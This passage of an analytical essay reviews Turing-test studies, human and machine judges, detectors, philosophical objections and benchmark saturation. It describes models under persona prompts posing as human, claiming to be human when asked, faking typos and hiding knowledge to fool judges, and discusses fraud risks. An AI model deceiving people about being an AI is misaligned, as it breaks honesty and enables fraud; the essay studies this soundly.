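People did much worse, and their results fell further with the newer model. Their sensitivity, d', fell from 1.36 to 0.77 when they looked for the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they looked for the human's. Zhao and colleagues don't apply the √2 correction for paired choices, so these values are about 1.4 times what they would be on the scale used earlier for three-party games. GPT-5, judging the same pairs, scored 2.09 and 2.01.

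The table applies the TV formula to each judge of the 120 GPT-5 pairs. The percentages for people and for GPT-5 as judge are estimated from d'. Each d' comes from a few verdicts per pair, and the usual correction for such small numbers caps it at about 2.6, so GPT-5's scores as judge are close to that limit.

| Judge | Reported result | Approximate accuracy | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| People looking for the human's answer | d' = 0.27 | 55% | 0.05 |
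| People looking for the AI's answer | d' = 0.77 | 66% | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | d' = 2.01 to 2.09 | 90% | 0.55 |
| Classifier | accuracy = 0.925 | 92.5% | 0.61 |

All four figures are limits on the same quantity. The classifier's result shows that GPT-5's writing differs greatly from people's. If we had only the results from people looking for the human's answer, we might conclude that GPT-5 writes almost exactly as people do.

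The figure of 0.61 assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent once the story is fixed, which is reasonable because the researchers paired them at random. There were eight stories, so 0.61 is an average over them. The figure also assumes that the classifier would do as well on new pairs, which is less certain. Zhao and colleagues don't make clear whether they measured its accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting. With 12 weights and only 120 pairs, testing it on the pairs used for fitting would overstate its accuracy. Even without that problem, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 0.875 to 0.975, and the lower end gives a TV of 0.5. But GPT-5 needed no fitting to these pairs, and its verdicts imply nearly the same TV as the classifier's, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the classifier alone.

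Some of the difference between human and machine text did disappear between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Measured in d', which Zhao and colleagues also use for judges, the classifier's accuracy fell by roughly a third, from about 4.2 to 2.9. People's sensitivity fell more, by 43% in one task and 75% in the other. The classifier's drop is only a rough estimate, because its GPT-4 score rests on two misclassifications, but it suggests that people did worse partly because the texts had converged and partly because they were looking for the wrong things.

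The cues that judges used fit the idea that people's rules for spotting AI lag behind the models. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges sensibly treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typos. Many judges still went by length and made little use of the newer signs. When looking for the AI's answer, judges who often used chatbots relied more on punctuation and typos and were more accurate, although they may differ from other people in other ways.

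Judges' inconsistency is further evidence of a readout problem, and it doesn't depend on the classifier. A pair of texts contains the same information whether the judge has to find the human's answer or the AI's, so a consistent judge would do equally well at both. People did clearly better at finding the AI's. GPT-4 was even less consistent. It had a reversed d' of −1.11 when looking for the human's answer and a d' of 0.79 when looking for the AI's in the same pairs, because it took length as a sign of whichever source it had to find.

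We also cannot learn which clues a model uses by asking it. GPT-5's explanations included many of the features that predicted its choices but often got their direction wrong. For example, it cited greater detail as a sign of AI, although it was more likely to judge detailed text to be human.

The judges read single written answers rather than live chats, so they couldn't ask anything, and nobody had told GPT-5 to imitate a person. A persona prompt can ask for typos and lighter punctuation, which would remove the differences that distinguished GPT-5's answers. The experiment shows that people can overlook a large difference, but it doesn't show that such a difference survives in a conversation with a model told to imitate a person.

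### New judges for old conversations

Researchers can check whether judges missed clues in a chat by giving the transcript to other judges. In a displaced test, these are people who took no part in the conversation, and in an inverted test, the judge is a machine.

Stuart Watt proposed the inverted test in 1996 to find out whether a machine attributes minds to others as people do. The machine passes if it tells apart the witnesses that people can tell apart and confuses those that people confuse. A machine that caught bots that fool people would fail Watt's test, but its success would show that human and machine text still differed.

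Early machine judges were poor at telling humans from AI. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human readers were all less accurate than the people who had asked the questions. Rathi and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4o, using the 616 student games described earlier. GPT-4o judged 49% of the transcripts correctly, a lower share than either the student readers or the original judges. Rathi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and AI.

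Their figures don't support that conclusion very well. GPT-4o called 81% of the witnesses human, so it was right about 92% of the people and only 25% of the machines. This strong bias lowered its accuracy because nearly two-thirds of the transcripts came from machines. With the two-party formula for d', which removes the bias, GPT-4o scores z(0.92) − z(0.75), or about 0.73. The readers score 0.69 and the original judges 0.81. GPT-4o separated people from machines about as well as the student readers, but it was much more willing to call a witness human.

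This average combines results for machines that are easy to detect and machines that are hard to detect. As a judge, GPT-4o classified ELIZA as a machine 84% of the time, but it classified another copy of GPT-4o with the TikTok prompt as human 95% of the time.

### The games that GPT-4.5 won

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, tested machine judges on Jones and Bergen's three-party games. They used the same 557 games as the HAL study, in which the live judges were right 54.6% of the time. Each machine judge received both transcripts from a game and had to say which witness was human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 75.9%. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, did best with 89.4%.

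Most of the language models' advantage over the live judges came from games in which the machine had no persona prompt. Opus 4.6 was right in 96% of those games and GPT-5.5 in 93%, compared with 69% for the live judges. When the machine had the persona prompt, Opus 4.6 fell to 59%, GPT-5.5 to 58% and the live judges to 40%. Both models were still better than chance over 271 games, but the persona had hidden most of the cues they relied on.

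The persona did not hide the machine from GPTZero, whose accuracy stayed about the same. Hager and colleagues don't give GPTZero's exact score for the persona games in their text, but we can work out a minimum. GPTZero was right in 498 of the 557 games, including 36 of the 61 with ELIZA. Even if it made no mistakes in the 225 games against language models without a persona, it must have been right in at least 237 of the 271 games against models with a persona, or 87%. The earlier formula then gives a TV of about 0.5 or more, if we again treat the two conversations in a game as independent.

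This is the best evidence that judges in the three-party test missed a real difference. The machines' task was to pass as human, the conversations were live, and the transcripts came from the same games in which judges chose the machine over the person.

The evidence from the best judges has two weaknesses. These judges are newer than GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, and Hager and colleagues point out that they may have seen text from those models in training. Jones and Bergen had also released their transcripts, so a later judge might have seen some of the test. Neither possibility can fully explain the judges' success, because the researchers also trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on some of the games, and it was right 78% of the time on the rest. A classifier that used only the witnesses' word frequencies did no better than chance, so the difference isn't simply one of vocabulary.

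According to Hager and colleagues, GPTZero uses the probability that a language model assigns to each successive piece of text. People have no comparable sense of these probabilities and would struggle to calculate them during a chat. But the approach doesn't guarantee success. DetectGPT, an open program based on the same general idea, was right only 46% of the time.

The persona prompt bans full stops at the end of sentences and apostrophes in contractions, which may itself leave a pattern. Plenty of people type like that, so it wouldn't look odd to a judge in one conversation. But people vary and slip, while a model may follow the rules in every game. A program trained on many examples can use that regularity, which someone reading a single chat can't see. This is only a guess, because Hager and colleagues withheld a detailed list of the cues that judges missed, in case developers used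 it to tune models to the benchmark.

GPTZero's results with ELIZA also show how specialised its method is. It was right in only 59% of ELIZA's games, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns typical of modern language models, and ELIZA's text doesn't have them.

### Seven chatbots ask the questions

In *When machines judge humanness* (2026), researchers at Université Paris Cité let machine judges ask their own questions, which judges reading old transcripts can't do. Seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each put up to ten questions to one hidden partner at a time and then gave a verdict. The partners were 20 volunteers and the same seven chatbots. Each chatbot played the partner once with a short instruction to act human and once with a detailed character. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine,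 the character was a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and sometimes makes typos.

The judges caught a machine in 3 of 98 trials. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that all three were among the 49 machines given only the short instruction, and that the judges caught none of the 49 given a character. They correctly recognised people in 123 of 140 trials. A judge that always answered "human" would have been right in 140 of the 238 trials, 14 more than these judges got right.

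Like GPT-4o, these judges answered "human" far too readily. But that bias would affect people and machines equally, and the judges called 97% of the machines human compared with 88% of the people (d' of about −0.7). They also gave machines a higher average probability of being human, 0.88 against 0.78. So they had reversed the labels, much as people did with GPT-4.5.

The judges' reasons suggest why. They most often cited an authentic personality (26%) and believable emotions (25%), both of which a language model can easily supply in writing. Inc. Russia reports that overly neat, structured answers exposed the three machines the judges caught. The detailed character removed that sign and cut the average answer to 39 words, close to the 38 that people wrote.

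### Why model judges succeed in some tests and fail in others

Language models identified 3% of the machines in Paris but judged more than three-quarters of the pairs in Inverse Turing Bench correctly. One reason for the gap is that answering "human" too often lowers accuracy on single transcripts but not on pairs, where the judge has to choose between the two. GPT-4o's d' of 0.73 in the student games corresponds to about 70% accuracy on pairs, although it classified only 49% of single transcripts correctly. On the same set of conversations, GPTZero was correct 77% of the time when it classified witnesses one at a time and 89% of the time when it compared two.

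Even if the Paris judges had seen witnesses in pairs, we would expect them to pick the right one only about 31% of the time, given their d' of −0.7. They needed a more accurate idea of how machines write, which newer models seem to have. On the same 557 games, GPT-4 was right 48% of the time, GPT-5.1 up to 68%, and GPT-5.5 up to 76%, though some small recent models scored below 50%. Qubit notes that the chatbots in the Paris study date from roughly the spring and summer of 2025, before most of the successful judges existed.

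Whether the judge is newer than the witness may also matter. In Paris, the same seven models served as judges and witnesses, whereas the best judges in Inverse Turing Bench came out after the machines they had to detect. Hager and colleagues want to know whether new models can detect their contemporaries. Zhao and colleagues' results show that a judge doesn't have to be newer, since GPT-5 was very good at picking out GPT-5's answers, but those answers were not disguised. Opus 4.6's score as a judge fell from 96% to 59% when older models used a persona, so a current model with a good persona might fool every current language model that judges it.

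Being able to ask questions seems to have mattered less than any of this, though the studies differ in too many ways to isolate its effect. The Paris judges could ask whatever they liked and did worst of all, while GPT-5 and GPTZero did well on texts they had not helped produce. Giving the Paris transcripts to Opus 4.6 or GPTZero, first one at a time and then in pairs, would show whether those conversations contained clues that the seven chatbots missed.

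## Does passing show intelligence, humanlikeness or skill at deception?

A program could still identify the machine in most of the games where a persona had fooled the judges, so passing doesn't show that a machine writes exactly as people do. Turing offered passing as evidence of thinking. Others have replied that a machine could pass because it is good at seeming human or at misleading people, and the experiments help to choose between these explanations.

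### Judging machines as we judge each other

Turing made his case in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to know that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, we can't observe other people's thoughts, so we go by what they say and do, and adopt what Turing called the "polite convention that everyone thinks". On his argument, we should extend the same convention to a machine that answers as well as a person.

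Turing imagined an oral examination on the machine's sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss answers like these as an easy contrivance.

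A machine that fails the test may still be intelligent, even if passing is evidence of intelligence. Turing conceded that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person. Slow, inaccurate arithmetic would likewise give away a man pretending to be a computer, but nobody would conclude that he can't think.

One objection is that we know more about other people than their conversation. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agrees that we credit others with minds because they are indistinguishable from us in the relevant respects, but he thinks a text conversation tests too few of them.

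Even if Turing's argument is sound, it may not apply to the recent results, because the games were little like the examination he described. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the preprint of their three-party study, Jones and Bergen (2025) note that few judges asked about knowledge or reasoning. The win rates are also hard to interpret as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 won about twice as often with the persona prompt as with the plain prompt, but telling it to act as if it knew less can't have doubled its intelligence. GPT-4o with the plain prompt did no better than ELIZA, although it is far more capable.

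### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that even a machine with a sensible answer to every question might have no intelligence. He imagines an hour-long test. People can type only a finite number of conversations in that time, so a large team could in principle list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The programmers might base the machine's replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

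When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second message, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it repeats this until the hour is up. Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

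Nobody could build the machine, because by Block's own rough estimate it would need about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences for each of 100 places in the conversation, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later response, rejects his conclusion on other grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

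Block's example is a good argument against defining intelligence as the capacity to pass, but a much weaker one against treating a pass as evidence of intelligence, because the models that passed can't work by looking up whole conversations. Suppose a judge sends four messages, each chosen from only a million possibilities. Storing a reply to every possible sequence would take about 10²⁴ entries. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so each would have to account for more than two trillion replies. The model must build its replies from patterns it reuses across conversations. Block says that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing but admits he can't say much about what this is, so we can't tell from his argument whether a language model has it.

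Another of Block's suggestions fits the experiments better. He wrote that a machine might need only a fairly small store of conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks to do as well as most people, because people misread questions, lose interest and ramble. Tricks should work well in a five-minute chat with a bored teenager who answers in a few words. ELIZA's win rate of 23% suggests that its tricks alone aren't enough. But Jones and Bergen weren't looking for the simplest program that could pass, so their results don't show how much intelligence a short test requires.

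John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980 holds that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Searle imagines sitting in a room with an English rulebook for answering written questions in Chinese. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Critics reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. A Turing test can't settle this dispute, because Searle grants from the start that the machine passes. Segersven and Henttonen argue more modestly, against Searle and Block, that describing a pass as surface mimicry understates how much competence a fluent conversation takes.

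### Questions that draw on a human life

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepted Turing's philosophical claim that a machine able to pass would be intelligent, but not his practical claim that people would soon build one. He objected that the test requires too much.

French thought judges could expose any machine with "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people form over a lifetime without noticing. For example, a judge might ask whether the made-up word "Blonkett" would better suit a perfume or a drain cleaner. Most people would have an opinion at once, though nobody taught them the answer. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French added that such questions can reveal even physical differences between the candidates. He concluded that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world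 as people do.

The best reply is that people leave traces of these associations in what they write. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) presented a simple algorithm that answers such questions using statistics from text, without a body or a childhood. Language models learn from far more text, and their success in ordinary games supports Turney. A machine evidently doesn't need a human life to pass as human in five or fifteen minutes of small talk.

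French's claim was about rigorous tests, though, and these judges, who could ask anything, mostly asked about each other's day. Some evidence supports him. Segersven and Henttonen describe a Turing test among rock climbers in which the model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In their own Finnish test, judges relied on signs of bodily or sensory experience in only 14 of 178 rounds of questions, and in those rounds they were right no more often than wrong. Fourteen rounds are too few to show whether a judge who pursued this approach would succeed.

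### Gullible judges and moving standards

Another objection, which Jones and Bergen trace to a 1964 work by the philosopher Keith Gunderson, is that people readily see human qualities in simple systems, so fooling them proves little. ELIZA's wins seem to confirm this, but many judges chose ELIZA because it didn't seem like an AI. They were mistaken about how machines behave, which is different from seeing a mind in a few stock phrases. Some judges may also have been gullible or inattentive.

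Turing knew that people could be fooled in this way. In a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes, he wrote that playing chess against a machine gives the feeling of facing "something alive", and that whether we see intelligence in an object depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the object. Gonçalves thinks Turing chose average judges because he expected experts to be biased the other way, tempted to deny that a machine is intelligent because they can explain how it works.

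This temptation resembles the AI effect, in which a task seems to require intelligence until a machine can do it, and then people decide that it never did. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), give the example of Pascal's mechanical calculator, which astonished academics three centuries ago because few people could do arithmetic well. At the Loebner Prize, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's 2024 essay in *Science* is about these "shifting conceptions of intelligence". Jones and Bergen suggest that people may now see social skill as the hardest human quality to imitate, because computers have mastered so much logic and arithmetic.

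People sometimes change the standard after a machine passes because they have learned something, even though the change can look like bad faith. Chess programs showed that a machine can play brilliantly and do nothing else, which is a sound reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. The three-party results are a similar reason for caution about small talk, because style and personality strongly influenced the judges.

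### A goal for AI, or a thought experiment?

Hayes and Ford wanted researchers to abandon the test. To win, a machine must hide any ability that people lack and constantly manage the impression it makes. One Loebner winner sometimes made deliberate typing errors, then corrected them at human speed. In their view, the test encourages researchers to build "an artificial con artist", while useful programs are often useful because they aren't like people. They compare the test to early attempts at flight, when inventors copied birds' feathers and flapping wings, and note that progress was faster once engineers stopped doing so.

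This is still good advice about what to build. But Hayes and Ford also claim that the game can't measure partial progress, and detection rates show that it can. In 2024, GPT-4 was much harder to identify as an AI than ELIZA, although neither was judged human as often as real people were.

Gonçalves replies that Hayes and Ford treated a thought experiment as the design for a practical one. According to him, Turing was content with chess as a testbed until 1949, when Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi raised objections. Turing's critics dismissed chess because it follows fixed rules, and they demanded mastery of language. The imitation game's focus on human conversation, which Hayes and Ford call parochial, was therefore a concession to these critics. Hayes and Ford also misreport Turing's forecast, giving ten minutes instead of five and treating 70% as the machine's success rate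 instead of the judges'.

*Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* notes that commentators changed the name from "imitation game" to "Turing test", and claims that Turing himself was always careful to call it a game. But Turing twice wrote "our test" in his reply to Jefferson.

Gonçalves gives a convincing account of why Turing wrote the paper, but Turing's purpose doesn't determine what a pass means now that people have run the experiment. Gonçalves thinks the experiment has taught us that machines can master language by learning from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He asks who would previously have said that using language takes no intelligence, which is a fair challenge to anyone who dismisses the result. But most of the evidence for this mastery comes from the models' writing in general, and they write just as fluently under the plain prompt that made them lose.

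### Seeming human

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test is fundamentally one of "humanlikeness". In Turing's day, lack of intelligence was the most obvious thing that would give a machine away, so reading the test as a measure of intelligence or of humanlikeness predicted much the same results. The two readings now predict different results, because judges take ignorance as a sign of a human.

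In the Finnish study, Segersven and Henttonen asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own persona prompt, and it produced similar advice. The prompt contains the line "Your aim is not to appear intelligent or helpful", along with advice to forget details, give evasive answers and avoid balanced arguments. The researchers did not need their own theory about Finnish people to get this advice, and the model passed using it.

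Critics usually complain that this kind of humanlikeness consists of superficial tricks, such as slang and missing full stops. Jones and Bergen answer that a three-party test compares the machine with a real person every time, so tricks alone can't win. They are right that the machine must converse coherently to have a chance. But if both witnesses chat competently, the judge can still choose between them because of a missing apostrophe.

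GPT-4.5 can't be more human than people are, so its win rate of 73% can only mean that it fitted judges' idea of a person better. GPTZero's success with the same transcripts shows that its resemblance to people was limited. The experiments therefore support a narrower version of Jones and Bergen's reading, in which the win rate measures how human a system seems to a particular group of judges.

### Passing as a member of a group

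The sociologist Harry Collins and his colleagues built a research method around that dependence on the judges. In their imitation games, an outsider tries to pass as a member of a community, and real members ask the questions. Segersven and Henttonen explain that the judges succeed when their skill at finding questions that separate members from outsiders exceeds the imitator's fluency. Learning to talk like a member normally takes years of contact, and Collins regards it as a form of expertise in its own right. Even second-generation Finnish Somalis have found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

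Segersven and Henttonen therefore predicted that a language model would fail in Finnish, which has relatively little training text and an everyday form very different from the written standard. The model passed. In the 23 rounds where judges explicitly cited colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human, they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In earlier games between people, by contrast, language had consistently been the most accurate clue.

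The same conversational behavior can be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. A foreigner who uses Finnish slang naturally has almost certainly spent years among Finns, but a model can learn the slang from text, so its use of slang doesn't show shared experience. The same caution applies to intelligence, because skills that usually go together in people may not go together in a machine.

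A weakness of Collins's account is that it can explain any result afterwards. A pass can be explained by the model's fluency or the judges' lack of skill, and a failure by the opposite. To test the account, researchers would need to measure the judges' skill separately, for example by having the same Finns try to identify human outsiders as well. Students did better than Prolific participants and the model struggled with climbers, which fits the idea that outcomes depend on the community, but none of these studies measured the judges' skill separately.

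### Standing in for a person

Jones and Bergen also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can take a person's place without the other party noticing. This reading avoids the dispute about minds, because a model can be used to defraud someone whether or not it understands the messages it sends.

The experiments directly support the claim that AI can deceive people in short text chats between strangers. They may understate the risk, because people outside an experiment aren't usually looking for a machine. Fraud also doesn't require a win rate of 50%. Even with the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 persuaded more than a third of judges who were looking for a machine that it was the human.

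A model that can take someone's place unnoticed can't necessarily do their job. Jones and Bergen suggest that models could fill parts of jobs that consist of short conversations, but the judges didn't need help with a task, such as getting a refund or a correct answer about a tax form. Most employers would want a helpline worker to know more than the persona that won the most games, a 19-year-old who doesn't know much. Jones and Bergen also mention friends, colleagues and romantic partners, but we share memories with these people that a judge could ask about, and the games between strangers didn't test that.

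The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned in 2023 about "counterfeit people", systems that imitate humans well enough to pass as them. Forged banknotes harm more than the people who accept them, because they make everyone suspicious of genuine notes. Jones and Bergen write that simulated company might similarly reduce the value of real human contact. It might also give whoever controls the systems influence over what people think and do. The test results support Dennett's premise that AI can pass as human. They provide less evidence about the consequences, which depend on how people behave outside an experiment. Suspicion already affects real people, though, since judges in two-party tests mistook roughly three in ten humans for machines.

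### Misleading the judge

A machine can win only if the judge wrongly believes it is human, whereas the human witness only has to be honest. Jones and Bergen therefore call the test an exacting measure of a model's ability to deceive. Some judges asked witnesses directly whether they were human, and a model that always told the truth would lose most of those games. If developers trained a model never to deny being an AI, its win rate would fall even though it was no less intelligent.

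Honesty gives the human witness only a small advantage, since a machine can also claim to be the real person. Some passages of Turing's paper suggest a way to remove this advantage. Jones and Bergen point out that if a man and a machine both pretend to be a woman, both witnesses have to deceive. A modern version could ask the person and the model to both pose as a retired nurse, for example, so that the judge couldn't rely on one of them being truthful.

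Anyone who runs the game rewards deception, even if, as Gonçalves maintains, deception was only a playful means to an end for Turing.

"Deceive" can mean causing a false belief or intending to cause one. The results clearly show that models can cause false beliefs. But ELIZA sometimes did too, and it has no representation of the judge or the judge's beliefs, so a win rate is not evidence of intent. A win rate also does not show how readily a model would mislead people without instructions to do so. Jones and Bergen told the models to convince the judge that they were human, and the Finnish prompt told the model to say it was human if anyone asked. An experiment on willingness to deceive would have to omit those instructions and record what the model says when a judge asks whether it is human.

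## Why does the detection rate stop tracking progress?

A score can measure progress only if more capable systems get better scores than less capable ones. The detection rate met this condition for a short time, roughly from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in 2025. It now barely separates models that differ enormously on other tests, because models have reached the target and because a new prompt, a new group of judges or a developer's policy can change the score when the model's ability hasn't changed.

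### When a test saturates

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest level anyone can expect. If the scores are that close but well below that level, the paper calls it stagnation, because a better kind of model may still pull ahead.

They measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best model and the fifth best with the gap that random error would produce:

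R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores and SE is the standard error of their difference. The index is 1 when the scores are equal. It falls to 0.37 when they differ by one standard error and to 0.02 when they differ by two.

Of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, because extra questions reduce random error. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those under two), but this trend wasn't statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four benchmarks kept theirs secret.

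Akhtar and colleagues suggest that a benchmark lasts longer if people keep writing new questions for it, especially ones designed to expose a model's weaknesses. Judges in a Turing test do this in every game, but the test still saturates because an AI reaches its target once judges can't tell it from a human.

### A ceiling in the middle of the scale

In a three-party test, a model that perfectly matches people has a win rate of 50%. A higher rate means only that the model fits judges' picture of a person better than people do, so a model that goes from 60% to 70% has moved further from a match. On a benchmark with an answer key, by contrast, a higher score is always better, up to the maximum of 100%.

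Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition because a benchmark can remain useful after models reach human level. For example, one chess program can reliably beat another even when both beat every human. But a test of how human a machine seems can't measure improvement beyond human level.

The win rate can still separate some models above 50%. With the same persona prompt in five-minute games, GPT-4.5 won 72.8% and LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56.3%, a gap far too large to be chance, so the test hadn't saturated by the statistical part of the definition. But it is hard to say which model did better, because GPT-4.5 won more often while LLaMa came closer to matching humans, missing 50% by 6 points instead of 23. GPT-4.5 itself came closer to 50% with the plain prompt, which left it 14.5 points short, than with the persona.

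Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a valid benchmark saturates, models may simply have mastered the task. It is fair to say they have mastered passing as human in a short chat with an untrained judge. But the detector GPTZero still picked out the machine in at least 87% of the games with a persona, so the judges reached their limit before the models' writing became the same as people's.

### Two models a year apart

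The 15-minute experiment is the clearest example because the same judges talked to an older and a newer model that had the same persona prompt. Jones and Bergen report that LLaMa-3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, won 84 of 151 games (55.6%), while GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, won 89 of 150 (59.3%).

The gap between GPT-5 and LLaMa is 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7 points in LLaMa's favour to 15 in GPT-5's. With about 150 games per model, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. Confirming a true gap of 3.7 points would take about 2,800 games per model. That is 1,400 hours of play across both models, with two people in every game, which is much more work than adding questions to an ordinary benchmark.

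These two results give a saturation index of 0.97, or "very high", under the default setting of Akhtar and colleagues, which replaces the number of trials with its square root so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. With the actual number of games, the index is 0.65, or "moderate". These figures are only an illustration, because the formula is meant for five models, not two. Akhtar and colleagues found that switching from the square root to the actual number put most benchmarks in a different band, although the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same.

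On a broad measure of capability, the two models are far apart. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark, of the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A model far above it should score nearly 100%, and the benchmark then can't distinguish it from an even better one. But a harder benchmark still can. Because some models have taken both, Epoch AI can estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and place every model on one scale. That scale has no maximum.

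Epoch AI chose the scale's arbitrary units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150. GPT-5's score is therefore fixed by definition, and only its distance from other models' scores is informative.

Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page of results for that model, gives LLaMa a score of 128, which is 22 points below GPT-5's. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Sampling error can't account for a gap this large. The 90% interval for o1, an OpenAI model with 142.7 points, is less than three points wide.

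Individual benchmarks show what the 22 points mean. On a mock version of a US mathematics competition, LLaMa scored 10%, while GPT-5 scored 91% according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, LLaMa scored 51% and GPT-5 scored 86%.

| | LLaMa-3.1-405B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2024 | August 2025 |
| Win rate, 15-minute games | 55.6% | 59.3% |
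| Epoch Capabilities Index | 128 | 150 |
| Mock mathematics competition | 10% | 91% |
| GPQA Diamond | 51% | 86% |

Models have continued to improve since GPT-5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an index score of 167 in September 2026, and the best score has since reached 173. GPT-5 ranked first when it came out and now ranks 71st of 242 models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and typically lasts about seven weeks. The three-party test can't measure this improvement, because if GPT-6 Astra imitated people perfectly, it would win 50% of its games, nine points less than GPT-5 did.

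The comparison is limited because the index summarises benchmark results, and neither of Epoch AI's pages lists a detection rate among them. GPT-5 could be much better at mathematics and science without being any better at small talk, and the ability to imitate people may have improved little between the two models. A win rate above 50% can't settle that question, because it doesn't show whether a model imitates people better or just fits judges' expectations better.

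The newest model in Jones and Bergen's games is GPT-5, which is now well behind the frontier. Segersven and Henttonen tested the later ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, but 36 games are too few to tell whether it did better or worse than its predecessors.

### Why GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA

The win rate is also a poor guide to ability when it is low. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o won 21.6% of its games and ELIZA won 23.3%. Allowing for sampling error, GPT-4o's win rate could be anywhere from 12 points below ELIZA's to 8 points above it. Yet GPT-4o can answer about half of graduate-level science questions correctly, while ELIZA rearranges the user's sentences.

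The two systems lost for different reasons. GPT-4o was fluent, but without a persona it wrote much as judges expect a chatbot to. ELIZA often made little sense, but some judges thought it was too rude to be an AI. It ignores questions and asks its own, which can seem rude if the judge assumes a person is typing. Some of its other wins may be due to careless judges.

The two systems tied at a win rate of about 22%, which is closer to stagnation than to saturation because both were far below 50%. They tied because greater ability can raise or lower a win rate. It helps a model follow the conversation, but it also makes the model sound more like an AI unless someone instructs it to hide its knowledge.

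Two equally capable models can also get different scores. GPT-4o and LLaMa both have 128 points on Epoch AI's index, but with the plain prompt LLaMa won 38.2% of its games, 17 percentage points more than GPT-4o. A curve that always rises with capability, like those in the index, couldn't fit these results and the tie with ELIZA.

### Prompts and honesty

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with both prompts, so their results can be used to compare the effect of the model with the effect of the prompt. GPT-4.5's win rate was 7 points higher than LLaMa's when averaged over the two prompts, while adding the persona raised the win rate by 28 points when averaged over the two models. Someone who compared two models from different studies, each with its own prompt, could easily mistake the effect of a better prompt for that of a more advanced model.

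Using one prompt for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because a prompt may suit some models better than others. Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt because it worked well with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, and later reused it with GPT-5. If win rates measured progress, GPT-5's lower win rate would mean that OpenAI's models got worse. The longer games may explain some of the drop, but a prompt chosen to suit GPT-5 might well have produced a higher win rate.

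The alternative is to find the best prompt for each model. That would be a fairer test of the models, but a model would look better if the researchers testing it spent longer searching for a prompt.

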